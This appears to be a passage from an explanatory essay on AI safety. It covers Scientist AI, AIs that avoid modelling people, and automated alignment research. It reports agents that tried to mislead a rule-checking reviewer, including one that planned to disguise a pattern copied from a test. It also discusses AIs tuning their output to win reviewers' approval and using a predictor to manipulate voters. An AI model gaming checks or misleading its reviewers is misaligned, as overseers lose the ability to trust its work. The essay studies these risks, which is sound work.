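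These figures are invented, and the theorem doesn't supply real ones. Bengio and colleagues argue separately that R should be small because a serious plot would require many false answers that support one another, which random errors rarely produce. They also argue that C should be small because nothing in training pushes the predictor towards harm.

This is a good argument for ruling out a long campaign of deception, as it is meant to do. It explicitly concerns harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause. But the system might need to give only one wrong number, such as 0.95 instead of 0.05 for "This rule will work", to get a bad rule past a reviewer. The argument therefore gives much less reason to rule out small acts of misdirection, though such an error would be more likely to come from ignorance than from any aim.

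The argument also depends on untested assumptions. Bengio and colleagues specify what the labelling of facts and claims must achieve, but give no algorithm for it. They assume that a system that learns to distinguish facts from claims using measurements and proofs will also do so in informal subjects, where direct observations are scarce, and that nobody has selected the data to make honest forecasts cause harm. They intend to train the system from scratch, so the argument doesn't cover existing language models.

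### Is it really not an agent?

A critic in the online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* thought the paper distinguished too sharply between agents and other systems. In the critic's example, a program that classifies chess moves by quality becomes a chess player, without any change to the program itself, as soon as someone uses its classifications to choose moves.

Another participant replied that agents are worrying because their outputs depend on what people will do with them. If people prepare to resist, an agent changes its output to get the same result. A predictor gives the same answer however people plan to use it, so they can get a different result by acting differently. This seems to be a real difference in disposition. But someone who always plays the classifier's top move will play exactly as well as an agent that uses the same ratings, so the two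 need not differ in capacity.

The critic also objected that several theories of the world might fit all the data and still make different predictions about things nobody can check. A very capable system could choose between them for its own purposes. An ideal Scientist AI would not choose, because it would average the predictions of all the theories, weighted by the evidence for each. A real one only approximates this average, and its developers might not notice if its errors were biased in one direction.

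*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises two further objections. The first is that a system can't learn cause and effect unless it can act or makes assumptions about causes. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because a system can learn from experiments that other people have run. The language models that forecast the results of economists' trials had not run any of them. The second objection is that a correct answer to "How can cancer be cured?" might include building an AI agent. The predictor would have no goal of getting the agent built, but a user who followed the plan would end up with one.

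### Three users of one predictor

Suppose a predictor estimates how much any message would change voters' support for a new tax. As in the earlier example with normal errors, the true effects average zero, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and the predictor's errors are equally large.

A pollster uses the predictor to forecast the effect of one speech that a politician has already given. A campaign uses it to score 10,000 messages and sends out the best. An automated agent is instructed to get a tax passed, with no mention of messages. The agent decides to score 10,000 messages with the predictor, tests the top ten on small groups of voters, and sends everyone the one that works best.

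| User | Who starts the search | Average shift in support from the chosen message |
|---|---|---|
| Pollster | Nobody | No message chosen |
| Campaign | Campaign staff | 2.7 points |
| Agent | The agent | 3.5 points |

The predictor is the same in all three cases and has no preference about the tax, so making it more disinterested would not change the results. The campaign can steer voters because its staff added a search and a way to reach people. The agent can steer voters further because it also learns from their responses, even though nobody decided to manipulate them.

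*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that a user could have Scientist AI model voters and help tailor propaganda. It also acknowledges that a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach a goal, carrying out the answer, and reporting the result.

The proposed defence is a guardrail that uses the predictor to estimate how likely each answer is to cause harm. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, so the system withholds the answer.

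The guardrail would work less well against the campaign, because the campaign asks 10,000 questions about 10,000 messages and hardly any single answer does harm. The predictor keeps no memory between questions, which helps prevent it from pursuing a plan of its own. But this also means the guardrail would check each question separately, unless the surrounding program kept a record of the whole search. The guardrail's designers would also have to decide whether ordinary campaigning counts as harm, which again depends on the disputed definition of manipulation. And someone with their own copy of the predictor could remove the guardrail.

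Bengio and colleagues' argument doesn't cover misuse of the predictor or the safety of agents built on it. If the argument's assumptions hold, a non-agentic design can make a predictor very unlikely to have any tendency of its own to manipulate people. But the design can't guarantee that nobody will use the predictor for manipulation or put it in a loop that acts on its answers.

Such loops are now common. In February 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* described the leading models as dialogue systems that could plan effectively over only a fairly small number of steps. Developers now routinely give models tools, memory and long tasks, and an engineer can build a simple loop around a model in an afternoon.

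Scientist AI is moving in the same direction. According to a 2026 interview by the podcast host Rob Wiblin, the main practical objection to it had been that people want agents. Bengio has since extended the design and believes the predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees, though critics doubt that it will be as sound in practice as in theory, or ready in time. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an agentic program that proposes an action, such as installing a software patch, and a predictor that forecasts the consequences. The predictor is a safeguard if the program uses these forecasts to reject harmful actions, but using them to rank drafts by their chance of approval would recreate the planner from the opening case.

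## Could an AI do useful work while modelling people poorly?

Anyone with a copy of a good enough predictor of people can use it to find ways to steer them, whatever its developers intended. Some researchers have therefore proposed AI that understands machines, molecules or mathematics extremely well but understands people poorly. Such an AI might design a safety rule that works, but it would have no model of the reviewer that it could use to find wording that gets a bad rule approved.

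### An AI that may not model minds

Yudkowsky's version is the *behaviorist genie*. A genie, in this literature, is an AI that carries out limited tasks for a user, and behaviorists were psychologists who studied behaviour without theorising about the mind. Arbital defines a behaviorist genie as an AI that may not model minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. For example, the approved models might let it predict that people will leave a burning building, but not infer what a particular programmer believes about the AI.

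Besides preventing manipulation, the ban should keep the AI from simulating people in enough detail that the simulations could suffer, and make it harder for the AI to improve itself. The restricted AI could still be extremely good with physical objects and technology. Arbital lists this as one of the few restrictions that might make an AI safer without making it too weak to matter. In 2021 Yudkowsky still thought people should want an AI that is superhuman at engineering and below human level at modelling and manipulating people, if such an AI is possible.

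The ban would be hard to enforce. Developers would need a reliable way to notice every attempt to model a person or anything people affect, even the wear on a bridge, which depends on who drives over it. An advanced AI might check its own reasoning and hand any problem that involves minds to the approved models. Alternatively, developers could build a simpler AI that can't improve itself and require it to get their approval before studying each new subject. They would have to watch it constantly, especially if it tried to open a new subject involving people every second.

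Today's language models are a bad starting point, because training on human text teaches them a lot about people. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world would be much less likely to develop models of people.

### Approval from a judge the designer has not studied

The main argument in Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* applies even if the AI has no bad intentions. They imagine a team that wants a very capable AI to design a new city's mass transit system. The team first tries the AI on data from invented cities, some of them outlandish. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and measurements. The team now has to decide whether to trust the AI with the real city.

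Kumar and Garrabrant think the answer depends on whether the AI has a model of human judgment. Without one, it can make a bad design look good only by accident, so the team's approval is fairly strong evidence that the design is good. But if the AI has such a model, its designs will be suited partly to moving passengers and partly to winning approval. The team can't separate the two by examining the designs more closely, because the AI has modelled how they evaluate them. Similarly, a test is a weaker measure of what students know if they prepared by studying past tests instead of the subject.

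The team loses an *independent audit*. Kumar and Garrabrant describe the loss as an increase in mutual information between the AI's outputs and the auditors' judgment. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero if the two are independent. Some of this information is harmless. A designer who knows that passengers hate changing trains will win approval with designs that really are better. The harm comes from information about the auditors' mistakes, such as a habit of skipping the maintenance budget.

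An audit can therefore be more or less independent. The company in the opening case lost much of its protection when its AI learned from thousands of earlier reviews. The company could regain some of it by sending the draft to a reviewer whose verdicts the AI has never seen. But the new reviewer would probably share some blind spots with the earlier ones, and the AI could still predict what persuades people in general.

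### What the restriction would cost

Kumar and Garrabrant admit that the transit system is itself a hard case for their proposal, because the designer has to know when people travel and how far they will walk to a station. Even abstract puzzles contain a little information about the people who made them.

It is also unclear how anyone would put such an AI to good use. Even if it could prove any theorem or build objects atom by atom, somebody would still have to turn what people want into precise tasks that don't refer to people, and explicit specifications usually leave out something people care about. An AI that models people can fill in these gaps by working out what its users meant. Kumar and Garrabrant don't regard their case as decisive. They suggest developers decide early whether an AI will model people, because an AI that has to model them should do it very well, and any other AI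 should preferably not model them at all.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, doubted that the behaviorist genie was worth thinking about until more urgent problems ran out. In a comment on the Arbital entry, he wrote that it would be shocking if people gave up so much usefulness for safety, since they would have to be extremely well coordinated and every reasonable way of controlling AI would have to have failed. He also expected little gain in safety. He thought that if developers could control an AI only as long as it didn't think about people, something was deeply wrong with it and would eventually cause trouble.

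His point about safety is strong if the worry is an AI that would harm people as soon as it understood them. It is weaker in the transit case, where the problem can arise without anything being deeply wrong. The designer does roughly what its developers trained it to do, but the team's approval becomes less informative because the designer has learned what the team approves of.

### Where Garrabrant and Shah agree

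Garrabrant and Shah discussed the idea in 2021. Garrabrant thought it plausible that an AI could do advanced science without models of people, that this would be safer, and that it might be enough to protect the world from more dangerous AI. Shah was slightly more pessimistic about each claim, and both thought the plan would probably fail. Garrabrant still wanted people to study it, because he saw no plan that was likely to work and few people were working on this one. Shah thought that training AI under close human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to succeed.

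They also largely agreed about what leads an AI to model people. Shah began by arguing that the task matters most. An AI for physics needs to know little about people and one for sales needs to know a lot, whoever provides the feedback. Some impressive work needs no model of people, such as playing Go or predicting the shapes of proteins, as AlphaFold does.

Garrabrant replied that oversight gives an AI information about people even if its task doesn't. Shah agreed, explaining that overseers can judge a physics AI's results by measurements that have little to do with people, but there is no known neutral standard for judging how it reasons. If they judge its reasoning too, their feedback will reflect their own habits and preferences, and the AI will learn these. Using made-up numbers, Shah guessed that such feedback might give a physics AI ten times as much information about people, but a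 sales AI only 1% more.

Limiting what an AI learns about people conflicts with having people oversee it. In MONA, for example, overseers approve each step, and an AI trained on their approval learns what they approve of. Without such feedback, the AI has to work out how to reason on its own, through something like evolution, and its reasoning may be alien and hard to understand. Garrabrant thought the two risks were too different to compare directly, so he wanted researchers to work on both. Shah agreed that they were different but still preferred to put resources into oversight.

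Shah also doubted that an AI's ignorance of people would keep protecting them as AI improved. He thought an AI limited to science would be safer if it was only somewhat smarter than people, because it would not know enough about them to deceive them. But a far more intelligent one with goals of its own might want more resources, study the people in its way, and learn about them very quickly. Ignorance limits what an AI can do now without changing what it would be disposed to do once it had learned more. Garrabrant, too, saw ignorance only as a way to get through an early period.

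Garrabrant and Shah were inclined to keep reasoning about agents in general out of such an AI as well, when someone asked whether it should count as modelling people. This would make the AI harder to use for alignment research, which is largely about systems that plan and deceive. Steven Byrnes asked them how an AI that can't interact with people could compete with other AIs or help solve alignment. Garrabrant's best suggestion was that it might help invent brain-scanning technology. Shah said he would bet against finding a workable plan, though not with 99% confidence.

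### Alignment research with an automatic score

An AI might do alignment research without predicting the people who judge it, even if it knows a lot about minds. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this kind of research on ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and inventing facts. For each failure, five AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain a small open model to misbehave less. Each agent read earlier work, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

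The score came from three to five public tests of the failure. For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

They combined these figures with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when results are uneven. A method that achieves 90%, 90% and 10% of the possible improvement on three tests scores 43%, compared with an ordinary average of 63%. A method that leaves any test unimproved scores zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

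They also kept one test for each failure hidden from the agents. This resembles the independent audit Kumar and Garrabrant wanted, but uses a test instead of a person. On all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden test. In another experiment, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% in an automated audit of the ten failures, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released.

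For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't see results and revise their ideas, and the agents' best method was the best of about 150. If each of those methods had been no better than a human idea, the best of 150 would still beat the best of four, the average number of human ideas per failure, about 97% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. The result is better evidence for the value of trying many methods against a reliable score than for the quality of the agents' ideas. Agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

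The agents did not need to predict a human judge to succeed, because no human judged their methods. They still knew about people, since Claude Opus 4.8 learned from human text, and reducing sycophancy requires some understanding of how users try to get agreement. A language model graded some of the tests, so the agents were partly optimising against a substitute for human judgment.

Before each training run, another copy of Opus 4.8 checked that the method followed the rules, and a few agents also tried to mislead this reviewer. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, eight of which involved such an attempt. One agent wanted to use a pattern copied from the sycophancy test, and reasoned that it could defend the pattern as generic if it varied the phrasing enough. None of the eight attempts reached the top three for its failure. But they show that an AI scored automatically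 still has an incentive to predict a judge if it needs someone's approval to run its experiments.

### When experts' judgment is the only measure

Much alignment research has no such score. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, note that many tasks people want AI to do to manage AI risk lack practical feedback from experiments and depend on the kind of argument used in philosophy. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated work on such tasks could look convincing and contain serious errors that neither people nor AI notice. Developers would then be wrongly confident that they had aligned a new system. This could happen even if no AI was trying to deceive anyone.

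*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then selected 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. The models had to pick the one that researcher preferred.

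The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, which is only just distinguishable from chance with so few pairs. None of the others clearly beat chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the preferences 77% of the time.

The human figure needs qualification because, before discussion, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. Readers of the online version of *TASTE* objected that the models had no chance to discuss their judgments, and that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. Baig and colleagues conceded that it might be fairer to say the models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion.

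Some of Fable 5's errors also arose because it, like the other models, gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, although the instructions said not to focus on this. It judged 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions correctly, so it must have done much worse than chance on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question.

### How much a weak judge can contribute

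Chen and colleagues' agents could pick the best of 150 methods because they had a score. If they had needed a judge instead, its accuracy would have limited what they gained from the search. Suppose that the quality of proposals follows a normal distribution, and that a judge's ratings have a correlation of ρ with quality. The share of pairs that the judge ranks correctly is then

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

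Getting 77% of pairs right requires a correlation of 0.75, and getting 60% right requires 0.31. The table shows the average quality of the top-rated proposal, in standard deviations above an average one.

| Who picks the best proposal | Number of proposals | Quality of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect automatic score | 150 | 2.6 |
| A judge who is right about 77% of pairs | 150 | 2.0 |
| A judge who is right about 60% of pairs | 150 | 0.8 |
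| A perfect automatic score | 4 | 1.0 |

With the weaker judge, searching 150 proposals is worth slightly less than testing four of them properly. The real loss is probably larger, because Baig and colleagues selected pairs with a clear winner, and most choices are closer. A weak judge is still better than none, so useful research doesn't strictly require an automatic score. But without such a score, AI gains much less from trying many ideas.

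These figures treat the experts' preferences as the true quality of a proposal, as *TASTE* also has to do. The test therefore can't distinguish a model that judges research well from one that predicts these researchers well. A model with better judgment than the researchers would lose points wherever it disagreed with them. Training a model to score higher also trains it to predict the kind of people who will oversee it. The 0.8 in the table is also roughly how much someone could raise experts' opinion of a proposal by searching 150 candidates with a predictor as accurate as Fable 5. The low scores are therefore discouraging for automated research but mildly reassuring about steering, and higher scores would weaken both conclusions.

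Baig and colleagues saw a small example of this when they gave models some of the researchers' earlier judgments. The judgments helped some models but not others, and in their explanations the models often relied on simple shortcuts, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked. Baig and colleagues left the earlier judgments out of the main test. The AI in the opening case has thousands of such judgments, and could likewise learn the reviewer's tastes instead of what makes a safety rule work.

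*IdeaTaste* (2026) found another sign that it is easier to make work look good than to make it good. Six models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals based on the literature available in 2025, and the researchers compared these with papers published in the same fields in 2026. The proposals had similar tasks and methods to the papers but rarely the same concrete approaches. In blind comparisons by experts, AI proposals came closest to the 2026 papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. A busy reviewer who judges by presentation would miss much of the difference in expected success.

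### Learning from results instead of verdicts

Developers can avoid training a model on its judges' verdicts by training it on what happened when people tried an idea. Chen and colleagues suggest building systems that forecast whether a method will work before anyone runs it. Such a forecaster would learn from experimental results and would not need anyone's opinion of the proposals. The company in the opening case could similarly train its AI on whether earlier safety rules stopped simulated attacks, and keep the reviewer's verdicts out of the data. The reviewer's approval would then be a more independent check, although the AI would still know how to write persuasively.

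This depends on having enough results to learn from. Chen and colleagues expect that some failures will appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. They also point out that automated researchers have no score to improve for failures that nobody has seen yet. If the company needs a rule for an AI more capable than any it has tested, it can simulate some attacks, but experts would still have to judge from arguments whether the real system might do something the simulations left out. An AI that helped those experts would need to know enough about them to explain its own arguments to them.
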